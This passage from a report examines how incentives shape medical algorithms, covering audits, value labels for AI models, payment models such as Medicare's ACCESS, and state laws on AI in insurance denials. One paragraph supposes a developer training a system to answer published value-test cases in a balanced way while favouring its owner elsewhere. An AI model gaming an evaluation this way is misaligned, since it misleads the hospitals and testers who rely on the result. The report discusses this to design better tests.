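| Overrides in both directions | Whether staff correct refusals as readily as approvals |
| Appeals, with a random sample of denials nobody appealed | How often the company was wrong when nobody complained |
| Contract terms and staff targets | Who earns more from each decision |

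An auditor needs these records together, because any one of them can mislead on its own. Suppose an insurer sends 20% of requests to reviewers, who refuse half of them, so it refuses 10% of all requests. It then changes the threshold and sends 35% to reviewers, who refuse 40% of them. An auditor who looked only at the reviewers would see their refusal rate fall from 50% to 40% and might conclude that they had become more lenient, but the insurer's refusals have risen from 10% to 14% of all requests.

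Auditors also need to check why reviewers override the software. If reviewers overturn 15% of its approvals and 1% of its refusals, its refusals may be more accurate than its approvals. Or the reviewers may have learned that approving requests gets them into trouble, as some naviHealth employees described. Independent clinicians could recheck a sample of approvals and refusals, and the auditor could find out whether staff who often overruled refusals lost bonuses or jobs.

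WISeR shows that oversight records can be useful and that somebody has to publish them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that people know how often human review changed the result in Texas only because somebody kept a record. CMS's warnings to its vendors became public only because EFF sued for them.

### Labels for a model's values

With a language model there may be no single label to review, because its priorities come from its training text, its raters and its instructions. Isaac Kohane and colleagues propose testing its choices instead. Their paper, *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, is part of a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

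In one example, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system that serves a fee-for-service hospital recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal that the scan earns the hospital money and waiting saves the insurer money.

In a harder case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia refuses food supplements. Of the clinicians asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Answers from fourteen language models were also split, and some included liability as a consideration.

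Kohane and colleagues want to build a large library of such cases. Doctors, patients, insurers, health-care leaders and others would record their choices, and developers or independent testers would then test an AI system on the same cases. A "Values In the Model" label would report how closely the system's choices matched each group's. For example, it might show that a system agreed with most insurers in 80 of 100 cases but with most patients in only 60.

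The label would also include the developer's statement of any viewpoint it had built into the AI, such as maximizing fee-for-service income. It would cover business decisions, such as favouring an organization's own services, and decisions for individual patients, such as how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. A logging system called MEDLOG would record what the AI did in real use, along with the clinical context.

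A label that describes only the underlying model could soon be wrong. GPT-4's advice on growth hormone changed when researchers told it to act as an insurer, and a company could give its chatbot similar instructions after testing. Testers should therefore evaluate the version that patients or clinicians will use, including the company's instructions, and repeat the test whenever those instructions change.

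A single overall rating could also mislead. In Basu's two test cases, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its advice 4.0 out of 5 for the heart case but 3.0 for the cancer case, so Basu concludes that labels should cover each medical field separately.

It is also unclear whose choices should be the standard. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports that Kohane is testing models in places including rural India and Chinese and American cities to see how well they match local decisions. A label can show that insurers and patients disagree, but a hospital still has to decide whose choices the system should follow. An individual patient may also disagree with most other patients, so the label is more useful to a hospital choosing a system than to a doctor treating one person.

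### What American vendors have to disclose

American hospitals have a right to some information about predictive tools, but disclosing most of it is about to become voluntary. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the federal standards for certifying health record software. Its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) introduced requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

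Since January 2025, vendors of certified software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. These "source attributes" include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, how well it performs and how the vendor will monitor it. Vendors must also manage each tool's risks.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation. The proposal, HTI-5, would have dropped 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 drops only 14. The rule still removes the source attributes and the risk-management requirement for predictive tools, though both remain in force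 until 28 December 2026.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules should deal with the safety of algorithms. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also presents the wider rule as a way to increase competition and give providers more choice. Most public comments on this part opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters said the main readers of the information were the staff who buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This seems a good reply, because a hospital can ask about a tool's funding and training data once, before buying the tool.

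The requirement had limits as a way to find misplaced incentives. It covered tools that came with certified health record software, so an insurer's separate length-of-stay model would normally have fallen outside it. Vendors had to inform the software's users, but not patients. A hospital that learned a tool predicted cost would still have had to work out whether cost was the right label.

After 28 December, a hospital can still ask for the same information in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so and asking again after every update. Large health systems probably have enough bargaining power to insist. A small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms and is less likely to have staff who can test the tool.

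### Access, disputed targets and paid auditors

Label review requires only patients' scores and information about their later health, both of which many hospitals already have. The reviewer doesn't need the source code, so vendors' frequent objection that audits would expose trade secrets is weaker here than it sounds. If a hospital doesn't record patients' race, it can estimate differences between groups from surnames and addresses, although the playbook's sources advise more caution when applying such estimates to individuals.

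Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to auditing how a company uses its scores than to auditing their accuracy. The insurer and its contractor may be the only ones with records of past thresholds, review times and contract terms. An auditor who saw only nH Predict's estimates and the patients' records could have tested the tool's accuracy without learning that managers had turned its estimates into targets.

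The objection that nobody agrees on the ideal target is harder to answer. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues discuss models that help decide whom to screen for lung cancer. Some predict who will get the disease, and another predicts how many years of life screening will add. Predicting years of life added seems closer to what patients want, but it could give Black Americans lower priority for screening because their average life expectancy is shorter, partly as a result of poverty and where they live.

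Without an agreed target, auditors may fall back on comparing how often the model selects each group. In the data that Coots and colleagues use, 74% of Black people, 62% of White people and about 35% of Asian and Hispanic people have a lung cancer risk above the 2% screening threshold. To select 62% of every group, a programme would need a threshold of about 2.6% for Black people and 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people. It would then fail to screen some Black people who would probably benefit, and screen many Asian and Hispanic people who probably wouldn't.

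An auditor shouldn't require Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare patients to have equally long nursing-facility stays, because their needs may differ and both payers may be covering stays of the wrong length. Reviewers can check whether several reasonable targets give the same answer, rather than settle on a perfect one. In the 2019 study, blood tests and counts of chronic conditions both showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. If the measures disagree, reviewers should publish the disagreement and explain who would gain from the choice of each measure.

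Auditors have incentives too, since the company they examine often pays them and may not hire them again after a bad report. A company could also get a favourable result without anyone lying, by testing several health measures and publishing only one that shows no bias. Suppose a model is biased, and any one measure has an 80% chance of revealing it. If the company tries ten independent measures, the chance that at least one shows no bias is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. To prevent this, the auditor could name the measures, groups and payers in advance and publish every result. A regulator or a group of hospitals could choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company.

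Value labels would also need a trusted organization. According to Basu, the group that proposed them concluded that no existing organization has the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics.

Test cases can end up in a model's training data. A developer might include them by accident, or might train a system to give balanced answers to the published cases while still favouring its owner elsewhere. Kohane and colleagues propose replacing the cases periodically. The testers could keep current cases secret and publish them after retiring them, so that outsiders can check whether they were fair. They could also compare the test results with the system's logs. If a system chose physical therapy for half of the back-pain cases in the test but for 90% of similar patients at a capitated insurer, the insurer would have to explain the difference.

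## Can testing and paying for outcomes correct the incentive?

An audit can show that a model has the wrong label or that a company has moved the model's threshold. It can't show whether patients do better with the tool than without it, and it doesn't change how the tool's owner makes money. Researchers can test whether the tool improves patients' outcomes, and payers can try to change the owner's incentive by tying its income to those outcomes. A payer can use either approach without the other, and the two fail in different ways.

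### Testing a tool on what happens to patients

An accurate tool helps people only if they can use its answers. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of invented medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do next. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any other source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and chose the right next step, such as calling an ambulance, in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. Testing the models alone would have missed this problem, though the figures may not apply to today's chatbots because the models are now old and nobody in the study was really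 ill.

Random assignment makes such comparisons fair, because the groups will be similar on average even in ways that no record captures. Assigning individual patients works well for a chatbot. It works less well for an alert, because a doctor who sees it for half of her patients may start watching for the same signs in the others. Researchers can assign whole clinics instead, but they lose precision because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results:

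effective number of patients = patients ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of patients per clinic, and ρ measures how similar results are among patients at the same clinic, from 0 to 1. With 12 clinics of 500 patients each and a ρ of 0.02, the 6,000 patients provide about as much information as 546 independent patients.

A hospital group that has already decided to buy a tool may refuse to leave half of its clinics without it. It can still randomize the order in which clinics start using the tool, which researchers call a stepped-wedge design. For example, three of the 12 clinics, drawn by lot, start in the first quarter and three more start each quarter after that. Until the last group starts, researchers can compare clinics that have the tool with clinics still waiting. The Washington Medicaid study lacked the protection of randomization, because the organizations chose which clinics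 switched. A staggered start is harder to analyse than a plain trial, because more clinics have the tool later in the year, so researchers have to separate its effect from other changes over the year.

Testing software that helps insurers refuse care requires a different study design. An insurer could approve a random sample of the requests it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it would refuse 10,000 requests for nursing-facility care but approves 1,000 of them at random. If 12% of those 1,000 patients return to hospital within a month, compared with 20% of the 9,000 it refuses, the refusals cause about 720 extra hospital stays (8% of 9,000). Nobody receives less care than they would have without the study. Insurers have little reason to volunteer, though, because a bad result would help anyone who sued them.

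### Which outcomes to count

Deaths and hospital stays are easy to find in insurance claims, but many patients who leave a nursing facility too early neither die nor return to hospital. They may be in pain or unable to wash without help, and researchers will learn this only by examining or asking them. The study should also follow people who never appealed a refusal.

Researchers need to report costs separately for each party. Suppose an insurer saves $3,500 by ending a woman's stay a week early. Her family then pays $1,200 for a home helper, and her daughter loses $1,500 in wages. The insurer records a saving of $3,500, but the combined saving is $800.

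### What each way of paying rewards

Even after a well-run trial, the owner can use the tool differently. Changing the payment is meant to give the owner a lasting reason to use it well.

| Payment | What it rewards | How an owner can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per use | Using the tool on more patients | Run it where the result can't change the treatment |
| Fixed payment per case, with AI included | Tools that cut the provider's costs | Take simpler cases and do less for each |
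| Shared savings | Spending less than a benchmark | Withhold useful care, or choose patients who already cost little |
| Outcome-based payment | Reaching a measured target | Choose patients who will probably reach it anyway, and neglect what nobody measures |

Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that fees per use suit AI less well than older devices, because software can run on every scan without a clinician deciding to order it. They reason that a fee encourages overuse when it exceeds the combined value of the patient's benefit and the clinician's saved time. If a reading brings the patient $10 of benefit and saves the clinician $15 of time, any fee above $25 encourages overuse. The fee also has to fall as computing gets cheaper, or the payer will overspend.

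The way Medicare usually sets prices makes this difficult. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of MedPAC, told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that Medicare bases prices on inputs such as a clinician's time and skill, but each additional use of an AI product costs almost nothing. Medicare's temporary add-on payment for hospitals is also limited to new technologies that add substantial costs, which may encourage developers to set high prices.

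Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, propose a fee per patient that would hold total spending steady:

fee with AI = current fee × share of eligible patients who now get the service

If an eye examination costs $100 and 40% of diabetic patients have one, the fee for the AI examination would be $40. The payer would spend the same $40,000 per 1,000 patients as before, but all of them could be examined. Abràmoff has a stake in such AI, yet this fee is lower than the specialist's fee he could have asked for. Under the formula, the fee is lowest where the fewest patients now get the service, which is where AI could add the most. The payer would also pay for examinations whether or not anyone's sight improves.

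Payment can affect the quality of a tool as well as its use. *Provider Payment Models for Generative AI in Healthcare* (Adida and Dai, 2025) models a developer who chooses a tool's quality and price, and a doctor who decides which patients to use it on. In the model, a doctor who isn't paid for using the tool uses it only for complex cases, and the developer invests too little in quality. With a high fee, the doctor uses it for everyone, so the developer makes it as cheaply as possible. Paying for the benefit to patients favours complex cases, where the benefit is larger, and some patients with simpler cases go without the tool even though they would benefit from it.

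Adida and Dai therefore suggest paying for the quality of the tool itself, and adding a fee per use where doctors respond weakly to money. The payer would need a good measure of quality, and accuracy against a poor label wouldn't be one. Their model covers tools such as AI scribes but not those that influence medical decisions, so it doesn't apply to paying for software that recommends treatment or helps refuse it.

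A payer could also pay nothing extra for AI and let hospitals buy whatever saves them money. Parikh and Helmchen note that hospitals can then bargain for guarantees, as they have with one heart device maker, which offered rebates of up to 45% if an implant needed revision. However, hospitals would have less reason to buy a tool that shortens patients' waits but doesn't save the hospital money.

Accountable care organizations are groups of doctors and hospitals that keep part of the savings when their patients cost Medicare less than a benchmark, so they should want AI that lowers costs. But *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026) quotes the Peterson institute's director, Caroline Pearson, as saying that these organizations have adopted AI more slowly than expected. She says they have to believe a tool improves health and lowers total costs, and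 the evidence hasn't convinced them. A hospital paid by fee-for-service can buy the same tool simply because it raises revenue.

If she is right, paying for outcomes creates demand for good trials but doesn't supply them. Medicare can do both through coverage with evidence development, which pays for a promising service only for patients who take part in an approved trial or registry. Navathe says that Medicare has rarely used it because it is slow and complex to run, and that Congress may need to give Medicare new authority to weigh clinical benefit when it pays for AI.

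### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays for results

Medicare is now trying outcome-based payment nationally through its ACCESS model, which started on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. ACCESS pays organizations to manage long-term conditions for people in traditional Medicare, using technology such as AI-guided exercise therapy or coaching by app. Under CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, a technology company can take part if it enrols in Medicare and appoints a physician to oversee care.

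CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the yearly amounts and targets through 2027. The table gives one target for each group of conditions.

| Conditions | First year | Later years | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or two of: high cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Systolic blood pressure below 130 mmHg, or at least 15 lower |
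| Diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 | For diabetes, HbA1c below 7.5%, or at least 1 point lower |
| Long-term muscle or joint pain | $180 | None | For back pain, disability score at least 8 points lower out of 100 |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 | For a depression score of 10 or more, at least 5 points lower |

These amounts include the 20% that patients owe, which an organization may waive for everyone. Of the $360 in the first row, Medicare's share is $288. It pays $24 a month until it has paid half, and holds back the other $144 until after the year ends. A patient counts as a success only if the organization reports every required measure on time and the patient meets every target. If at least 50% of patients succeed, the organization earns the full payment. Below that:

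share of payment earned = success rate ÷ 50%, with a minimum of one half

An organization with a 40% success rate earns 80% of the payment. Medicare also cuts payments by up to 25% if too many patients start similar care elsewhere, but it applies only the larger of the two cuts.

The payment rises with an organization's success rate only between 25% and 50%. An organization at 10% earns as much as one at 25%, although Medicare may expel it, and one at 80% earns no more than one at 50%. CMS plans to raise the threshold in later years.

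Some ACCESS payments still depend on activity. Doctors who review updates about an ACCESS patient can bill about $30 up to three times a year, plus about $10 for helping the patient get started. *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), from the pharmacists' association NCPA, promotes this to members as $100 per patient for three contacts a year. By comparison, the organization responsible for improving a patient's back pain gets at most $180.

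By mid-September, Medicare had accepted 160 organizations into ACCESS, and private payers covering 165 million people had pledged to adopt similar payments (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*). *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) lists heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco as additions for next spring. In late November, Medicare was still mailing people letters about the programme. The first patients won't complete their 12 months until July 2027, so nobody can yet say whether ACCESS works.

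ACCESS also includes a randomized trial. In the first year, Medicare assigns 10% of eligible people who want to join to a control group, which keeps its ordinary Medicare benefits but can't join for 12 months. This split needs about 2.8 times as many patients as an even split for the same precision. Because everyone randomized already wants to join, the trial compares similar groups, which the payment formula doesn't do. If a company recruits only people who are likely to improve, its control group will contain the same kind of people, and the trial will show little benefit.

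### Earning the bonus without helping anyone

In an example with invented numbers, two companies each enrol 100 patients under the ACCESS formula. Easier patients have a 70% chance of meeting their targets with or without help. Harder patients have a 20% chance without help. Company A provides no useful care, while Company B raises the harder patients' chance to 40%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
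| Easier patients | 80 | 20 |
| Harder patients | 20 | 80 |
| Successes expected without any help | 60 | 30 |
| Actual successes | 60 | 46 |
| Additional patients who met their targets | 0 | 16 |
| Share of payment earned | 100% | 92% |

Company A earns more although it has helped nobody. It could find its easier patients with an AI model that predicts who will meet the targets, and the more accurate the model, the better this would work.

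CMS has tried to prevent this by measuring improvement from each patient's own starting point, which gives organizations less reason to avoid people in poor health. But the starting point still affects how much a patient has to improve. A man with a systolic blood pressure of 131, a body mass index of 28, and neither prediabetes nor high cholesterol has to lower his blood pressure by just 2 points and gain no more than 5% in weight. Another man, with a blood pressure of 165 and a body mass index of 36, has to lower his blood pressure by 15 points and lose 5% of his weight, yet an organization can receive at most $360 for either man.

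Patients can also improve without treatment. People often seek help for depression in a bad month, so many of their scores would fall anyway (regression to the mean). An organization can submit a final depression score up to 180 days before the year ends, and the success still counts if the patient gets worse after that. An organization that checks often could therefore submit the score from a good week.

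A company may also meet a target in ways that raise Medicare's spending or harm the patient. The payment doesn't include the cost of drugs, so a company could reach a weight target with an expensive medicine that Medicare pays for separately. An older patient whose blood pressure falls so far that she becomes dizzy still counts as a success on the blood pressure measure. CMS says it will monitor for excessive treatment and may remove organizations that persist in it.

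### Did penalties for readmissions cost lives?

Medicare has tied payment to an outcome before. Since October 2012, it has cut payments by up to 3% for hospitals where more patients than expected are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Readmissions fell, but critics feared that hospitals were turning away people who needed to come back.

Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about 8 million Medicare hospital stays in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of discharge had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before Medicare announced the readmission penalties. It rose by a further 0.49 points after the announcement and another 0.52 points once the penalties began. The death rate after pneumonia also rose faster than before, but the rate after heart attacks didn't.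 The increase came mainly from patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping sick people out.

Khera and colleagues (2018) studied the same programme and three conditions. They found that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia were already rising before the penalties began, and that the trend didn't change when they did. MedPAC also concluded in 2018 that the programme hadn't raised mortality. The two research teams disagree partly about what would have happened without the penalties, and no hospitals were randomly exempted for comparison.

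One of Wadhera and colleagues' results weakens the case for harm. When they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of 30 days of discharge, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions after the penalties began. Counting from admission includes deaths in hospital, so some of the rise after discharge may reflect dying patients leaving hospital sooner. The evidence doesn't establish that the penalties killed people, but it doesn't rule out harm to some groups.

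The benefits are also disputed. Ody and colleagues (2019) found that 48% of the apparent fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions came from a change in claim forms around the same time, which let hospitals list more diagnoses. This made patients appear sicker, which lowered the risk-adjusted rate even if the number of readmissions stayed the same.

### Choosing practices that already save money

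An organization can also select the doctors it works with. Medical Economics' *Optimization or cherry-picking?* (2026), a commentary by the physician Robert Resnik, warns that companies that assemble accountable care organizations could use AI to do this. Resnik helped lead a network of 12 clinics that ranked among the top performers in an earlier Medicare programme. When the network looked for a new partner, he writes, almost every company proposed splitting up the clinics or leaving some out to increase returns, with little change to patients' care.

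In an invented example, the benchmark is $10,000 per patient. One practice already spends $9,500, so a company that recruits it gains $500 per patient to share without changing anything. Another practice, with a lot of help, cuts its spending from $11,000 to $10,400, saving $600 per patient, but still misses the benchmark by $400. Real benchmarks also account for a practice's past spending, which reduces this advantage, but software can search thousands of practices for those with the most favourable combination of benchmark and spending.

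Resnik argues from experience and gives no data on how often companies use AI this way, but his warning still matters when interpreting the programme's results. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* that accountable care organizations returned $2.5 billion to Medicare in 2025, their most so far. That total alone doesn't show how much came from better care and how much from practices that were already cheap. Resnik would reward organizations that take on struggling practices and improve them, and require them to disclose who receives the savings.

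### What can make selection harder

Risk adjustment compares each organization's results with those expected for its patients. In the example of the two companies, Company A would get no credit because its 60 successes match the 60 expected, while Company B would get credit for 16 because it had 46 successes and only 30 were expected. ACCESS will use risk adjustment in its public directory of results, but its payment formula uses the unadjusted success rate.

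The adjustment works perfectly in the example because the payer knows which patients are easier. In practice, a payer's formula might include age and diagnoses, while the company's model also uses data on who answers messages promptly. The company can then select patients using whatever the formula leaves out. It can also change the formula's inputs. If Company A recorded enough extra diagnoses to lower its expected successes from 60 to 45, it would appear to have helped 15 people.

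Following patients for longer would reveal blood pressure that rises again once the payments stop, and strokes and falls that take years to occur. But a small company can't wait five years for its income, and many patients will have moved or changed insurer by then. ACCESS counts patients who drop out as failures, so an organization gains nothing by letting its most difficult patients leave. The same rule also makes people without a stable address or phone less attractive to enrol.

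Medicare could prevent selection at enrolment by assigning each organization all the patients in an area who have the condition, or a random sample of them. This would conflict with patients' freedom to choose, which ACCESS preserves, and organizations could still neglect some patients afterwards. For example, with a 50% threshold, an organization could use AI to rank its patients by their chance of success and concentrate on the top half.

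Medicare could deal with most of these problems by paying for the difference in success rates between an organization's patients and a randomized control group, because Company A's difference would be zero. But chance would heavily affect small organizations' results. If an organization had 200 patients and 20 controls, and about half of each group succeeded, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 12 percentage points, nearly as much as the 16 points that Company B achieved. Medicare could therefore pay only large organizations this way, or small ones that agreed to pool their results.

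## What do regulators and courts require?

Paying for outcomes changes what an owner earns from a tool, but the law can also forbid some uses, however profitable. As of December 2026, the most detailed American rules cover individual decisions to refuse care. Rules on design deal less with incentives, and the main laws on payment are much older than medical AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in May that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare, so most new law comes from states and federal agencies.

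### Rules on how a tool is designed

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools," meaning any tool, with or without AI, that a hospital or insurer uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, these organizations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

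A hospital could easily miss a bad label while carrying out this duty. It would have had to examine the cost-based risk score, which used age and sex as inputs, but the racial gap came from the score's label. The hospital could check every input without asking what the tool predicts. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a label that harmed all groups equally might not break the rule.

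The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians if it lets them check the basis of each recommendation and doesn't analyse images or signals. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. Software that reads scans still needs review, and software that advises patients directly may need it too.

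The 2016 law also exempts administrative software for health facilities, including software that analyses past claims to predict future use of care, which is close to what the cost-based score did. The FDA would probably not review an insurer's length-of-stay model either, if the insurer used it only to decide coverage.

Neither the discrimination rule nor FDA review requires anyone to disclose who profits from a label or threshold. An FDA reviewer may ask how many cases a threshold misses, but not whether the hospital would earn more with a lower one. Vendors of certified health record software are separately required to disclose who funded a predictive tool, but that requirement ends on 28 December.

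### What Medicare Advantage insurers must consider

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient. They must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations, the clinical notes and Medicare's own coverage criteria, according to the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code. Insurers may add criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish them with the supporting evidence.

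CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) allows an insurer to use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but not to end coverage on that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. It also can't use AI to shift its coverage criteria over time. If the patient files a fast-track appeal, the insurer must prove that ending coverage is correct.

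Under these rules, an insurer couldn't stop paying on day 17 just because a model predicted a 16.6-day stay. It could still use the prediction to schedule a reassessment for that day, and the regulation's section on medical necessity doesn't limit how often it may reassess. Suppose each reassessment has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding a patient ready to leave. Over two weeks, weekly reassessments would wrongly end coverage for 19% of patients who need the full two weeks (1 − 0.9²), and daily reassessments would do so for 77% (1 − 0.9¹⁴).

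In November 2024, CMS proposed going further by requiring plans to provide services equitably whether decisions come "from humans or automated systems," according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). CMS dropped the proposal in April 2025, according to its *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025). The courts have not decided how far an insurer may rely on a prediction. The UnitedHealth case may not settle the question, because the surviving claims concern what the company promised its members.

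### California and the states that followed

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, became a model for other states. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the specific medical issues may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A refusal sent to the treating clinician must include the reviewer's name and direct telephone number. A plan also can't stop care already under way until the treating clinician has agreed to a new care plan.

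RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen. This table compares eight of the laws.

| Law | In force | What the human reviewer must do | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Decide, after considering the patient's own case | Reviewer's name; the state may inspect the tool |
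| Texas SB 815 | Passed in 2025 | Make the whole decision to refuse | The state may inspect the tool |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | Decide, after considering the patient's own case | Reviewer's credentials; share of denials aided by AI |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | Use "independent medical judgment" | Nothing specific to AI |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | Make the denial, though AI may do the first review | Reviewer's qualifications |
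| Colorado HB26-1139 | January 2027 | Review and approve the denial | The state learns where the insurer uses AI and who oversees it |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 2027 | Take part in the review as a clinical peer | No explicit disclosure duty |
| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | Use independent medical judgment | Whether the insurer uses AI |

Texas has the strictest wording, because an automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly," according to the American Medical Association. Most of the others forbid only refusals based solely on AI. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) forbids the medical director to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source." The bill never mentions AI, and this wording would cover a fixed-rule system like PxDx or a nurse's advice. By contrast, a pending Oklahoma bill requires human review but not independent judgment, and doesn't stop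 the reviewer from relying on the software, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*.

California, Washington and Colorado also require the software to consider the patient's own records and not rely solely on group data. These laws rule out simply applying a group average to each patient, but they still allow a model trained to predict a poor label, such as the number of days patients stayed instead of the number they needed.

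From 2028, Illinois will require a person to make or review every decision to cut a payment by downcoding the claim, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

### Where state power stops

These state laws don't protect people in self-funded health plans, in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, lets states regulate insurance companies but not these plans, which cover about two thirds of American workers who get health coverage through their employer. Illinois's law also excludes them explicitly. Employers usually hire an insurer to run these plans, so the same company can use the same software for two neighbours but have to follow state AI law for only one of them.

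Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so California's rule on stopping care doesn't apply to the nursing-facility patients whose coverage ended early, even though it addresses their situation.

Congress and the president may further limit states' power to regulate AI. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate it, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that they were increasingly doing so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most state laws about refusing care would probably survive, depending on the bill's final wording, because they regulate how insurers use AI rather than how companies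 develop it. After the November elections, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicted that the patchwork of state laws would continue but that a federal standard was possible.

Congress has also argued over prior authorization itself. In June, a House committee voted to block WISeR. In July, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat a separate attempt to end it, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Lawmakers introduced further measures on AI in health insurance in September, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Returns With Sweeping AI Bills Targeting Superintelligence, Health Insurance* (2026).

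Participating insurers have voluntarily promised to start adopting a common electronic format for most prior authorization requests in January 2027, according to *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (2026), which features an executive of the insurers' trade association. The format could speed up decisions without changing who profits from them. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) found in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that some insurers declined to sign an update to an earlier pledge.

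### Does human review work when the reviewer is rushed?

A doctor who signs one refusal a second can't have considered each patient's history, so that practice would break California's law. One EviCore doctor described a minimum of fifteen cases an hour, or four minutes each, which is harder to judge. Four minutes may be enough for a simple scan but not for a long hospital record. The AI provisions in California, Washington, Arizona and Colorado set no minimum review time and no limit on caseload.

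An insurer has little financial reason to give doctors more time to review each case. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 requests for a $1,000 service, and 200 of those recommendations are wrong. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on each case catches 160 of the mistakes. At $150 an hour, the reviews cost $50,000, and the insurer pays another $160,000 for the care it would have refused. A doctor who spends one second on each case catches none of the mistakes, and the reviews cost about $42. A licensed doctor made every decision in both cases, but careful review costs the insurer about $210,000 more. A regulator would need records of review times and penalties large enough to exceed that difference.

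Staff targets can undermine even a slow review. A federal rule for most private health plans, including self-funded ones, bars them from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing claims reviewers based on how likely they are to support denials. The rule doesn't cover Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth set its length-of-stay targets. Even where it applies, an insurer could describe such a target as a measure of accuracy.

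The laws also allow software that only approves requests. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) expressly lets algorithms approve care, and Colorado's law permits "expedited approvals." Quick approvals help the patients who get them, but a company can also use such software to raise denials by sending more requests to reviewers, as with EviCore's "dial." Texas's stricter wording might cover this if a court decided that choosing which requests to review was part of the refusal.

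This gap probably matters more than a ban on automatic denials. In a 2025 survey by state insurance commissioners, 68% of companies selling individual health insurance said they used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and only 12% to deny them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department.

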